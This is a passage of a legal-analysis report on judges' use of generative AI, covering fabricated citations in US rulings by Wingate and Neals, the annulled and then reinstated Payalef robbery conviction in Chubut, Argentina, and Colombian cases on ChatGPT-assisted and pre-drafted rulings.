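While drafting, Wingate's clerk could have found the extra plaintiffs by comparing the names in the draft with those in the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit and lists who is suing whom. That comparison requires no legal judgment, though it was a little harder than usual in this case because the plaintiffs had already changed the list of defendants once by July. The CorMedix errors took more work to find, because someone had to open each cited decision, look for the quotation and check how the case had ended.

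Both judges relied mainly on later review by other staff, and both said the draft never reached that stage. Neither explained how an unreviewed draft was posted on the public docket as his ruling. Grassley had asked each of them what checking he had done personally, but neither judge said whether he had read the text before it went out. Whether he read it matters more than the missing citation check, because a judge who has read a draft closely has at least considered the reasons, even if some of the citations are false. If he hasn't, a losing party has a much better argument under the *Cojocaru* test that he did not put his mind to the case.

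The explanation that a draft slipped through also doesn't account for *Cousins*, which was in the corrected order. If the corrected order was the finished version the clerk had meant to post, the normal review had missed a nonexistent case. If it was the bad draft with the reported mistakes fixed, chambers had corrected the errors the other side listed without rechecking the rest. The second seems likelier, because the errors that Grassley says the state's motion identified concern parties, facts, witnesses and the text of the law, not case citations. Either way, chambers had been told that the order was unreliable and still issued a corrected version that cited a fabricated precedent. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter three months later.

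In both cases, the losing side's lawyers caught the errors. The state objected after two days and CorMedix's lawyers after about three weeks. Both knew the file and had every reason to look for mistakes. They were also almost the only outside check available, because parties usually cannot immediately appeal a restraining order or a refusal to dismiss a case. A party without a lawyer could have lost under the same ruling and never known that its quotations were false.

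### Whether the same result makes the errors harmless

US appeal courts disregard harmless errors, meaning mistakes that did not affect the parties' substantial rights. Both judges reached the same result again after the errors became known, so one can reasonably argue that the false text changed nothing.

At the appeal hearing on 31 August 2026, Smith asked Robert McDuff, the lawyer for the Mississippi plaintiffs, whether the use of false information from AI was a serious matter. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that McDuff agreed it was, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. McDuff could also have pointed out that the restraining order had expired and that the state was appealing against a later injunction. Wingate had issued that injunction after hearing live witnesses, and it listed the correct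 parties and quoted the law through both sides' briefs.

The injunction still drew on the corrected restraining order. To show that the plaintiffs were entitled to sue, Wingate cited and reaffirmed his finding in that order, adding that the new testimony strengthened the point. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeal judges asked more broadly whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Under that framing, the uncertainty counts against the party defending the order. This seems fair to the state, which could not find out what had influenced the judge, but it is hard on the plaintiffs, who could not find out either.

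The errors in the original restraining order are hard to call harmless, because some of them concerned factors the judge had to weigh. A judge granting such an order must consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win, whether they would suffer harm that could not be repaired later, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. The order misquoted what the law bans, which bears directly on the plaintiffs' chance of winning. The supposed cancellations at three universities were evidence of harm, and the four missing witnesses may have been too. The plaintiffs had filed real sworn statements with their request, and Wingate could have based the same order on those, but readers of the version he issued could not tell whether he had.

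The judge reached the same result a month later, but that is only weak evidence that he would have reached it anyway. By then he had already ruled for the plaintiffs and publicly dismissed the errors as clerical, and changing his mind would have suggested that they mattered. A fresh decision by another judge would be better evidence. Under the Fifth Circuit's order, another judge will now make one, though while following the Fifth Circuit's instructions about the law.

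Neals's second opinion is more persuasive because he justified the same result without the invented statements and the misreported cases. But the first version might still have harmed CorMedix if nobody had objected. The company could have spent months defending itself over two remarks it says it never made. Investors who sue for fraud have to identify each misleading statement, and the statements that survive a motion to dismiss determine what evidence the company must hand over and affect how much it might pay to settle.

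### What the concealment added

Wingate wrote that he took the order down because leaving a flawed ruling on the docket would be confusing and people representing themselves might cite it. Neals gave almost the same reason. The concern is real, but a first-page notice that the court had withdrawn the ruling would have addressed it without hiding the text.

The original order bound Mississippi's officials for three days in July. Wingate then replaced it on the docket with a corrected version, whose date suggested that it had been in force all along. The appeal judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith wrote that they were "grateful" and "lucky" to have it. Wingate defended the docket as accurate because the entry showed that he had replaced the order, and he noted that the court clerk's office keeps a copy of the original. But the entry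 didn't show what had changed, so members of the public had to find the state's exhibit to learn that.

Wingate's silence also made it harder to tell how much the AI had contributed. Smith wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Haynes did not join the majority in suspecting a policy agenda. Nothing public shows that a model wrote Wingate's legal analysis, and he has said that the clerk used one only to gather information from the docket. He could have answered the point about AI if he had disclosed the clerk's prompts and the draft in July 2025. Without that record, readers can suspect that the software wrote any argument they dislike. Fabrications in one document thus damage trust in parts of another that a person may have written without AI.

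Wingate told the state's lawyers on 1 August that they would get no explanation, then gave one in October after a senator wrote to him. He was still presiding over a politically charged lawsuit. Both judges kept some distance by replying through the judiciary's administrative office, but it would have been better for the court's independence if they had given the same facts in an ordinary order to the parties, who were affected by the ruling and had asked first.

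Neals was more open than Wingate. He said at once that the opinion was a mistake and promised a new one, which he dated separately. But he too gave no public explanation for the mistake until Grassley wrote to him, and the only earlier explanation came from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. This does not show that candour saved him from being removed from the case, as Wingate was, because the CorMedix opinion never reached an appeal court.

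### The new procedures

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft. With this simple rule, staff would have caught the citation to *Cousins*, because they could not have printed a case that doesn't exist. The printouts also let the judge check quotations against the real text without having to search for it.

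But Westlaw printouts would not have exposed the extra plaintiffs, the missing witnesses or the cancelled programmes, and the printing rule does not cover statutes. Wingate did not say whether the second clerk also compares the draft with the case file. Attaching the complaint, the law and any sworn statements the draft relies on would extend his idea to the errors in his order.

Neals put his ban in writing and says he has strengthened his review process, but gives no details. His policy is stricter than the federal judiciary's interim guidance, which allows chambers to experiment with AI. A written rule makes it harder for staff to claim they misunderstood, but it is no easier to enforce than the two prohibitions the intern had already ignored. The ban's scope is also unclear, because Neals distinguishes generative AI used for drafting from ordinary research tools with built-in AI, which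 he regards as unavoidable. Both judges' chambers already used citation-checking software with AI features, and both say that clerks verify its results.

Neither letter describes a new control on the last step, when someone posts a file to the docket. Both judges blame the posting of the wrong draft, so the obvious remedy is for the judge to confirm the exact file before it is posted. The letters also do not mention keeping prompts and earlier drafts. If another false quotation appears in a ruling from one of these chambers, the judge will again have to rely on the staff's account of what they did.

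## The Esquel conviction: annulled for AI use, then restored

Neither of the two US judges disclosed the prompts or drafts that would have shown how much of his ruling came from a chatbot. In October 2025, an Argentine appeal court annulled a robbery conviction over a similar lack of disclosure, even though nobody had found an invented precedent in the ruling. The province's high court reinstated the conviction five months later. The two courts disagreed about whether appeal judges should examine how a judge produced a ruling or only the reasons written in it.

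### The trial and the stray line

On 17 November 2023, someone broke a window at a flat in Esquel, a town in the Patagonian province of Chubut, and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted Raúl Amelio Payalef of the robbery. In his written ruling of 4 June 2025, he sentenced Payalef to two years and six months in prison.

The evidence came mainly from security cameras at three nearby addresses. According to the later appeal ruling, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), a police officer who watched the recordings reported that he recognised Payalef and that a car in them matched Payalef's grey Renault Clio. A forensic expert could not make a full comparison from the images but concluded that the man in them looked very much like Payalef. The prosecution never played the recordings at the trial, so Richeri relied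 on what the officer and the expert said about them. Three defence witnesses said Payalef had been working near another town.

Payalef's lawyer, Horacio Hernández, argued that a resemblance meant little in a town where many people share his client's Mapuche ancestry. He also asked Richeri to exclude the recordings and the expert's report. He said he had been unable to check any formal record of how the police copied the recordings, and that the defence had been unable to observe the expert's work because it was due to start on 3 January but the report was dated 8 January. Richeri announced a guilty verdict at the end of the trial, saying briefly that he considered both pieces of evidence valid and would give his reasons in writing.

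In Point IV of the written ruling, Richeri rejected both objections because the defence had not shown that the missing records or the gap between the dates had harmed it. He added that experts commonly examine the evidence on one day and date the report on another. A line just above the Point IV heading had evidently come from a chatbot: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste:".

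Richeri knew more about computers than most judges. He had been a prosecutor on a specialist cybercrime team and taught courses on digital evidence, according to *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025), the AI Incident Database's English version of a La Nación report.

### What the directives required

On 1 April 2025, two months before the ruling, Chubut's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, adopted rules on AI in *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025*. The court acknowledged that its staff were already using such tools and let them continue under conditions. A model may suggest ideas or produce drafts, but a person must make the final decision after considering the particular case.

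The main safeguard is "mandatory validation", which requires trained professionals to check that everything a model produces is correct, relevant and consistent with the law before it enters a case. Users must also compare answers with reliable sources and protect confidential information, including by anonymising it and using secure platforms.

Two omissions in the directives became important in Payalef's case. The directives do not expressly require judges to tell the parties that they used AI, name the tool or keep their prompts. They mention transparency only as a general aim, and its absence as a risk of AI. They also don't specify what should happen to a ruling if a judge ignores them.

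### Why the appeal chamber annulled the conviction

Hernández appealed the conviction and sentence but did not mention the chatbot's line, which was near the top of page four. The three appeal judges, Carina Estefanía, Martín Zacchino and Hernán Dal Verme, noticed it when they checked how Richeri had answered the objections to the evidence. On 15 October 2025 they annulled the conviction on their own motion, meaning neither side had raised this ground.

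Each judge wrote a separate opinion. Estefanía thought that Richeri had at the very least failed to supervise the software properly, since he had signed a ruling with part of its conversation in it. This seems right, because even if he read Point IV closely, a review that missed the line above it falls short of mandatory validation. She also held that the principles of transparency and supervision obliged him to disclose his use of AI. That went too far, because the directives contain no such rule.

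Zacchino considered whether a subordinate might have written the line, but Richeri had no such staff, and the line's neutral Spanish was typical of a chatbot (an Argentine would more naturally write "acá tenés" than "aquí tienes"). He did not think the line alone was enough to annul the ruling, because the directives permit AI. He then examined its wording. "Re-edited" could describe harmless help with style, but the text included the names of Payalef, the police officer and the expert, so Richeri had apparently entered them into the tool. "Without citations" meant that readers could not check the argument's sources. "Copy and paste" showed that some of the text came from a model, but not how much.

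The judges did not discuss a less suspicious reading of "without citations". Some chatbots attach source markers to their answers, and Richeri may simply have wanted a text without them. At the start of the ruling, he had promised to use simple language so that the accused could follow how he reached his decision. The line also suggests that an earlier version of Point IV existed, but it does not show whether Richeri or the model wrote that version.

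Dal Verme wrote that without knowing the tool or the prompt, nobody could tell what Richeri had asked the software to do. He might have asked it to improve his prose and hide the citations so that the writing looked like his own, or he might have handed over the decision. Dal Verme therefore treated Point IV as a bare assertion, which Chubut's code of criminal procedure does not accept as a substitute for reasons. He also asked whether the model had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes and whether that had biased its answer. Richeri knew Payalef's record because it affected the sentence, but a defendant can at least ask a judge he suspects of bias to step aside.

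Estefanía also objected to the end of Point IV, where Richeri says that he had accepted both pieces of evidence for the analysis he had "developed in the following pages". To her, this suggested that he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid, which is the wrong order. This was the chamber's weakest argument. Judges often write the parts of a ruling out of sequence, and Richeri had already announced at the end of the trial that the evidence was valid. The wording suggests only that he, or the model, wrote Point IV last.

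All three judges also worried that Richeri had delegated the decision itself. Argentina's constitution guarantees a "natural judge", meaning that only a court established by law before the events may try a person. If a program decided whether the key evidence was valid, Payalef did not get such a judge on that question. The chamber never found that this had happened, but it annulled the conviction because it could not rule it out. Estefanía called delegation probable, and Dal Verme left the question to the high court's disciplinary powers.

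The chamber ordered a new trial before another judge, who could not impose a longer sentence. It barred the prosecution from using the new trial to show the recordings it had failed to play at the first. The appeal judges declined to rule on the objections to the evidence, because Payalef would then have lost the right to have a second court review that ruling.

Estefanía conceded that without the stray line the judges "would never have discovered" that Richeri had used AI. This is a problem with the chamber's approach, which can punish only judges who forget to delete such a line.

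### Why the high court reinstated it

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut ruled in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that the chamber had examined the wrong thing. All five judges who signed the decision had attended the session that adopted the AI directives they were interpreting.

They started from the province's code of criminal procedure, which allows a court to annul a decision only if an irregularity affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The rule resembles the American harmless error rule and is meant to prevent courts from overturning convictions because of formal defects or guesses about what happened in private.

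In defining what an appeal court reviews, the court held that a judge must give logical reasons that others can check but does not have to list the tools that helped produce them. Reading scholarship, looking up precedents, talking to academics and using software belong to the judge's private preparation. By law, a judge's deliberation is secret. The court reasoned that if judges had to account for every source they used or rejected, they would be less free to decide according to their own understanding.

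The directives did not change this, because they regulate how judges behave and cannot add grounds for annulment to those in the code. The high court confirmed that judges must follow them and described human control and data protection as duties of office. A judge who breaks the directives breaches a duty, but the ruling stands unless someone shows harm. The court also held that being unable to reconstruct how Richeri wrote the ruling did not prove that software had replaced his judgment.

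The high court had the better argument on the status of the directives. Guidelines that do not mention disclosure are a poor basis for annulling a conviction over non-disclosure. Entering the names into a chatbot may have broken confidentiality rules, but this had no obvious effect on the verdict. The high court printed Payalef's full name in its ruling, whereas the chamber had used initials.

The judges were less careful in applying their test. They said they saw no concrete harm, but they never discussed what Point IV said. Doing so would have forced them to address a factual error. In rejecting the complaint about the missing police records, Richeri referred to the video evidence as "presented and played", although nobody had played it at the trial. Zacchino had pointed this out in a footnote but based nothing on it. A model might have added "played" because video evidence is usually played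 in court, or Richeri might have made the mistake himself. Mandatory validation should have caught it either way.

The error was also relevant to the appeal, because Hernández had complained that Richeri convicted his client without seeing the recordings, and the ruling described them as played. The error does not prove that Richeri would otherwise have excluded the evidence, but it was the best available sign that the AI-edited passage had treated Payalef unfairly. A court that reviews only the written reasons should have examined it.

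### Can sound reasons show that a judge reasoned?

Written reasons have never proved that a judge thought about a case, but a coherent answer to Hernández's objections used to be fairly good evidence that someone in the judge's chambers had understood them. Now that a model can write such an answer, an appeal court can infer much less from it about the judge who signed it.

The high court could reply that it doesn't need to know what Richeri was thinking. Chubut's constitution requires rulings to have adequate logical and legal grounds, and if Point IV provides them, Payalef has reasons that he can challenge on appeal. A passage that Zacchino quoted from the legal scholar Fernando Díaz Cantón even supports this view. According to Díaz Cantón, a ruling lacks reasons if the judge left them out, however good the thinking behind it, or if the reasons given are irrational. A sound argument that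 the judge included but may not have devised fits neither description, so the chamber's conclusion that the ruling lacked reasons is hard to reconcile with his definition.

In addition to sound reasons, the high court required that every decision come from the judge's "autonomous reasoning" and that human control be real, critical and complete before the ruling is issued. An appeal court cannot confirm either from the text alone, yet the high court rejected the chamber's way of checking whether judges had met these requirements.

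This matters most where the law leaves room for choice. One judge might reasonably have excluded the expert's report because the defence was misled about the date, and another might have admitted it because the date made no difference to the comparison. If Richeri asked a model what to do and accepted the answer, the choice may not have been his, even if the reasons were sound.

Reviewing a ruling's text works better when the text cites sources that can be checked. In *Shahid*, the Georgia judges could see that the order relied on cases that did not exist. Point IV had no citations to check. An appeal court that examines only the reasons will catch fewer problems as judges learn to remove citations and stray chatbot remarks, although it can still catch false statements about the trial, such as the one about the video.

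### Can a defendant show harm without the prompts?

A defendant can prove some kinds of harm, such as an ignored argument or a misquoted witness, by comparing the ruling with the case file. But Payalef could not show from the text that the decision to admit the evidence had come from a model, or that his criminal record had influenced the model's answer. If proof existed, it was in a chat history that Richeri controlled and, according to the high court, did not have to reveal.

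Parts of the high court's decision are in tension on this point. The court held that the stray line and the missing record did not prove "by themselves" that software had replaced the judge's reasoning, which implies that stronger evidence might. But it also called any review of the judge's deliberation unacceptable. A defendant may therefore have a right to a human decision but no way to get evidence that he was denied one. The losing side also bears the burden of proof under the Canadian *Cojocaru* test, but it may use evidence of how the judge put the reasons together.

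Estefanía cited an article of the procedure code that forbids judges from delegating judicial functions to subordinate staff and makes the resulting acts invalid. If the article also covers software, a defendant who proved delegation might not have to show any further harm. The high court did not mention the article, so whether it covers software is still an open question.

Payalef had faced a similar demand at his trial, when Richeri told him he had not shown how the missing police records harmed his defence. The comparison is not exact, because the prosecution had those records in its file and had attached them to the formal accusation. Hernández could have used them to test how the police had copied the recordings, but he had no comparable file on the prompts.

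The high court's argument from secrecy is also weaker for a chatbot than for a judge's private notes. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, an article on the case, points out that a judge who consults an outside tool sends information to a private company's servers, often abroad. The company may therefore hold part of a deliberation that the defendant cannot see. Secrecy still has a purpose here, mainly to protect judges from pressure by the parties and other officials, but the appeal judges could preserve most of that protection by reading the prompts privately. They could also ask the judge for an explanation. The chamber's ruling doesn't mention any attempt to get one from Richeri, whereas Colombia's Constitutional Court questioned the judge in its own ChatGPT case.

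The chamber's approach would have solved Payalef's problem by holding the uncertainty against the judge, but it would also have burdened others. The victims and witnesses would have had to go through a second trial because of a passage that may have needed only a light edit. If other courts had adopted the rule, any AI-assisted ruling without an adequate record of how the judge used the software might have been open to challenge. That could have affected a great many decisions. BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that administrative courts in the neighbouring province prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026.

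Argentine courts have also applied a harm requirement to lawyers' use of AI. In August 2026, Diario Judicial (2026) reported that a criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, had found pieces of a chatbot conversation in a lawyer's appeal. The judges held that AI use is not a separate ground for nullity and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and on whether anyone suffered harm. However, the other side can answer a lawyer's text before the court decides, and Payalef had no chance to answer Point IV before the ruling.

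### What a traceability rule would achieve

The chamber treated traceability as a legal requirement, but it took the idea from sources that do not bind judges in Chubut. Estefanía relied partly on an opinion by the Ibero-American Commission on Judicial Ethics, which advises courts to use explainable systems and to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. Dal Verme quoted José Ignacio Pastore and Nicolás Stegmayer, who argue that the case file should record every use of AI in a criminal case, including its effect and whether a person validated the result. If Richeri had followed their proposal, the case file would have answered many of the chamber's questions about him, but no rule in force required him to do so.

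Giammalva Bonfigli objects that traceability, as the chamber applied it, detects carelessness rather than delegation. He also doesn't accept the natural judge argument as it stands, because judges sign clerks' drafts too. He thinks a court should be able to verify that the judge critically reviewed the text, whoever or whatever produced it.

He concedes that this is hard to verify with clerks too, since an overworked judge may sign dozens of their drafts unread, but a court can at least question and discipline a clerk. For chatbots, he proposes that judges record the tool, the questions and the answers, check the content, and sign a statement adopting the reasoning as their own. They would also anonymise personal data before entering it and tell the parties that they used AI.

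A dishonest judge could still evade these rules by using a personal phone and recording nothing. Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that no control eliminates fraud but argues that a record would make breaking the rules riskier. A record would also help honest judges. If Richeri had written Point IV himself and asked only for a stylistic edit, a saved conversation could have shown this within minutes and perhaps avoided the annulment and the second appeal.

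Neither Chubut ruling gives judges much reason to keep such a record voluntarily. Under the chamber's approach, a judge who wanted to avoid questions was safest deleting all evidence of AI use. The high court made disclosure less risky, because admitting AI use does not automatically annul a ruling, but it gave judges no advantage for disclosing. A written duty to keep a record would be clearer than either approach. The city of Buenos Aires requires court staff to document their use of AI, according to Giammalva Bonfigli. In October 2026, the high court of La Pampa province told judges to verify AI output and label documents prepared with its help, as El Diario de La Pampa reported in *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026).

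### The unfinished appeal and the disciplinary referral

The high court sent the case back to the appeal chamber, with different judges, to decide the objections the first panel had left unanswered, so its decision did not make Payalef's conviction final. The new panel must follow the high court's view on AI, but it can still conclude that the camera evidence was invalid or too weak to convict him. No decision from the new panel appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

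The first panel had also asked the high court to consider whether Richeri should face discipline over his use of AI. That referral was still pending when Giammalva Bonfigli updated his article after the reversal, and no result appears to have been published since. Richeri remained on the bench. *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (Guajardo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he convicted a man of sexually abusing a child and attached a letter to the girl explaining his decision in plain language.

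Chubut's Council of the Magistracy, which investigates complaints against judges, closed a misconduct case against Judge Richeri on 19 November 2026. Three lawyers had accused him of selling litigation courses online, making improper remarks on social media and failing to step aside from a case. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) lists no allegation about his use of the chatbot, so the council's decision did not settle whether he had breached the AI directives. The high court had said that breaking them was a breach of duty, but no penalty for it is publicly known.

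## Colombia: a ChatGPT-assisted ruling upheld and a conviction drafted before the trial ended

The Argentine courts argued over Richeri's use of a chatbot without knowing at what stage he had used it, but timing was central to two Colombian cases. In 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld a ruling that reproduced four answers from ChatGPT, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. In 2025 the Supreme Court took a criminal case away from a judge whose office had drafted a conviction, apparently with some help from AI, before closing arguments.

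### Four questions about a child's therapy

A mother in Cartagena could not afford transport to her son's autism therapies or the fees her health insurer charged for them. The Constitutional Court calls her Blanca to protect her son's privacy. She filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for asking a judge to protect a fundamental right. In December 2022 a municipal judge ordered the insurer to waive the fees and provide transport. The insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the order.

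The circuit judge's ruling had eleven numbered parts, which the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) describes in order. He stated his thesis in the eighth part and listed the relevant articles of the constitution in the ninth. In the tenth he set out a 2016 precedent about another autistic boy, whose mother had asked for the same transport and waiver. In the eleventh he concluded that the insurer had not disproved Blanca's account of her poverty and that the fees were a barrier to her son's care. He announced only after this conclusion that he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted".

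The judge put four questions to the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 and copied them into the ruling with the answers. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fee is a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. The answers supported his position on every point, with some hedging. He added that he was trying to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that he had checked the information.

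The judge can't have checked ChatGPT's answer thoroughly. It said the exemption came from Law 1753 of 2015, which is a national development plan. The rules were actually in a 2004 agreement, a 2014 circular and a 2016 resolution of the health authorities. A reader could easily miss the error without opening the law, because the similarly numbered Law 1751 of 2015 is Colombia's main statute on the right to health.

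### Why the ruling stood

Two Constitutional Court justices and the national ombudsman pressed the court to take the case. The court then decided on its own initiative to examine the use of ChatGPT, asking whether a judge or a program had made the decision and whether the reasons were genuine. The judge testified that he had reached his decision by traditional means, including searching case-law databases, and had used ChatGPT much as he might use a library's index.

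The court found no breach of due process. The judge had analysed the facts, the evidence and the law himself before using ChatGPT, so it had not replaced him.

The order of a ruling's parts is weak evidence of the order in which the judge worked, as Richeri's Point IV showed. A judge could consult a chatbot first and paste in its answers last. The questions also count slightly against this judge, because someone who has already decided has little need to ask whether judges should grant such claims. The 2016 precedent is better evidence. Its facts were nearly identical, and the municipal judge had already ruled the same way, so the circuit judge did not need ChatGPT to reach the result.

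The ruling would also stand without any of ChatGPT's text. The court did not put its test that way, but this explains why the wrong statute did not invalidate it. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court warned that a fabrication the judge fails to notice can make the reasons false and the ruling invalid. Here the decision rested on other sources, whereas the judge in *Shahid* had relied on the fake cases.

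The Constitutional Court did find a fault in the order, but it was unrelated to AI. The lower judges had granted the boy transport only to his therapies, although he also needed it for specialist appointments and tests. None of the four questions put to ChatGPT concerned transport. The judge had used the tool on points he had already settled in his own analysis.

In March 2024 three members of the court's staff put the questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again from separate accounts. One used the judge's exact words, another added that a Colombian labour judge was asking, and the third claimed to be a law student. In 2023 ChatGPT had answered the question about the exemption with a plain yes. This time the judge's exact wording produced a reply that rules vary by country, and the other two prompts produced versions of "it depends". When the staff asked about the court's own precedents, only the prompt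 that mentioned a judge produced a clear yes.

The Corte Constitucional concluded that ChatGPT's answers change over time and with context. It reported only one run of each version, so the test can't separate those effects from the randomness in how the software picks words. Whatever the cause, a judge may rely on an answer that a colleague would not get. The court's staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. The reply was no, and the court took this as a sign that the tool knows its limits, but a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what it can do.

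### Assisting a judge and replacing one

The Esquel chamber had worried that a program might have taken the natural judge's place. Colombia's Constitutional Court held that the natural judge must be human. A decision made by an AI system without a judge's own assessment is invalid, however simple the case.

A judge may not let AI interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, supply the reasons or make the decision. The court allowed AI for administration, for support such as finding precedents and spotting repetitive cases, and for correcting or summarising text that a person then reviews. Such support must not involve creating content or solving cases. A judge may ask a general chatbot what autism is, or which sources to consult, but not how to resolve the dispute.

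The Cartagena judge broke these rules by putting content created by ChatGPT in his reasons. The Colombian court called this improper use but upheld the ruling after examining how he had worked and finding enough human reasoning to support the result. In practice, it set a much higher threshold for invalidity than for misuse. Chubut's high court later made a similar distinction between a judge's breach of duty and the validity of the ruling, but it refused to examine how the judge had worked.

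### The criteria for later use

A *tutela* ruling normally binds only the parties. The court extended this one to the whole judiciary and set out twelve criteria for using AI, four of which contain most of the practical demands:

- **Transparency.** Judges must tell the parties that they used AI, where its output appears in the ruling and what data they entered. They must also explain how the tool works, why they needed it and how they know how to use it properly.
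- **Responsibility.** Judges need training in the tool and must be able to account for the origin and suitability of what it produces. They should avoid systems whose inner workings nobody outside can examine.
- **Checking.** The court's name for this is "seriousness and verification". Judges must closely examine the tool's sources, limits and risks in relation to the case before them.
- **Privacy.** Judges must protect personal and sensitive data, and may not enter non-public case information into a privately owned system.

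Other criteria include human control, the prevention of risks such as bias, and a ban on substituting software for human reasoning.

The Cartagena judge met the privacy requirement because he had entered nothing about the boy or the parties. He failed on responsibility because of the wrong statute and because he had asked leading questions without giving the tool any context. He had printed his questions and the full answers, far more than Wingate, Neals or Richeri disclosed at the time, but the court considered this only partial transparency because he had not explained how the tool worked or how much its answers depend on context.

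For a routine order, a judge may spend more time explaining the software, its limits, the need for it and his own training than he saved on the draft. The court worried that searching with a chatbot and then verifying the results could add to judges' workload. It also observed that AI use had come to light only when judges declared it. If so, requiring this much explanation from judges who disclose could lead others not to disclose their use.

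### The national guidelines

The court gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's judiciary, four months to issue guidance. In a survey of more than 3,000 judicial staff, the council found that 30% used AI at work and 91% wanted internal guidelines (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). In a plain-language summary of the judgment sent to every court, the council also explained that due process had not been violated because the judge decided before he used ChatGPT. Judges who read the summary could have learned to decide before using AI, or only to place the AI passages at the end of their rulings.

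The guidelines, available in English as the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), date from 16 December 2024 and bind all judges and court employees. They sort permitted uses into three groups that require increasing care. Staff may use AI fairly freely for emails, translation and scheduling. They must review the output in detail when they search case law, prepare procedural orders or improve the wording of a ruling. They have special duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy when they use a tool to summarise testimony, help with the reasons for a ruling or simulate possible outcomes of a specific case. For anything else, staff may use only generative tools that the council has provided or approved.

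A list of duties then narrows these permissions. Staff should avoid the free versions of commercial chatbots, like the one the Cartagena judge used. They must not present generated text as their own or enter confidential data into tools that keep or share it. For the more sensitive uses, they must also avoid tools whose training data they can't trace to its source. Read literally, this would exclude most commercial models.

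The Higher Council of the Judiciary also tells staff not to use AI to assess evidence, and not to give reasons or reach decisions "based exclusively" on a tool's answers. These limits are hard to apply alongside the permissions. Anyone who summarises a witness's testimony has to choose what matters in it, which is a step towards assessing it. A judge who adds a sentence to a chatbot's reasoning could claim not to have relied on it "exclusively". The article that permits simulated outcomes also does not require the judge to decide the case first.

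### A conviction in the case file

Nine months later, in September 2025, a criminal court in Cali was about to hear closing arguments in the trial of a man accused of sexually abusing a child under 14. While preparing for the hearing, his lawyer found a judgment in the digital case file that convicted his client and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

The defence asked the judge to step aside because she had already formed an opinion, but she refused. The Sala de Decisión de Tutelas N.º 2's *STP21973-2025* (2025) reports her explanation that a member of staff had uploaded a draft by mistake, and that the draft was meant only to let her add the parties' closing arguments. Only the defence had seen it. A second judge in Cali also rejected the request.

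Both judges reasoned that an opinion disqualifies a judge only if it commits her to a position she could not abandon without contradicting herself. They concluded that the draft did not commit the trial judge to anything, because an employee had written it and she had neither reviewed nor changed it. They also maintained that it contained no assessment of the evidence. The accused filed a *tutela* against their decisions, but the regional appeal court refused it on 23 October, holding that both judges had followed the law.

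On 2 December a panel of the Supreme Court's criminal chamber reversed that refusal. It found that the file was a draft written for this case, not a template with a new name typed in. The draft contained transcribed testimony from the child, her sister, the experts and the defence's witness, and a finding that the prosecution had proved guilt beyond doubt "in the Court's judgment". It described the closing arguments and the announcement of the verdict as if they had already taken place, with the exact date, and it appeared to bear the judge's signature.

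The panel concluded that the presumption of innocence requires acquittal and conviction to remain equally open until the court announces its verdict. An accused man who learns that the court has already written his conviction knows that his lawyer's closing speech cannot change the outcome. The panel also concluded that a judge must both be and appear impartial, and that a reasonable observer who saw the draft would doubt that this judge could still decide freely.

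The Sala de Decisión de Tutelas N.º 2 also inferred that the judge had actually made up her mind. This is the weakest part of its reasoning. The signature on the draft supports the inference, but staff can add a signature, and the panel did not refute the claim that she had never reviewed the text. It did not need to, because the doubt about her appearance of impartiality was enough to disqualify her.

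The panel moved the case to the next court in line without annulling the trial, so a judge who did not see the witnesses will decide whether to believe them. The panel accepted this drawback to secure an impartial judge, but it is a serious one in a case that depends heavily on a child's testimony.

### How much turned on AI

The outcome depended very little on AI. The panel ordered a new judge for reasons that would apply equally if a clerk had written the whole document. In that part of its decision, the panel mentions AI once, as one of several signs that the document was a finished conviction.

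It turned to AI separately at the end. After the child's testimony, the draft contained an analysis that began by thanking the user for "sharing the testimony" and described itself as an assessment of how useful the testimony would be for a conviction. The analysis covered the child's credibility, corroboration, intimidation and the standard of proof, then ended with an offer to draft an analysis of the evidence for the judgment.

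The panel held that this went far beyond the permitted uses, because the national guidelines forbid judges to let AI take over the assessment of evidence. But it only urged the Cali court to follow the guidelines in future. It noted that nobody could know whether the analysis would have appeared in the final judgment.

The stray lines are still useful evidence of prejudgment because they suggest that whoever used the chatbot wanted support for a conviction, though without the prompt one can't rule out that the software introduced that aim. They also raise a privacy problem that the panel mentioned only in general terms. Someone had apparently given an AI tool a child's account of sexual abuse, and the decision does not identify the tool or establish whether that person had removed her name.

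### Before or after the decision

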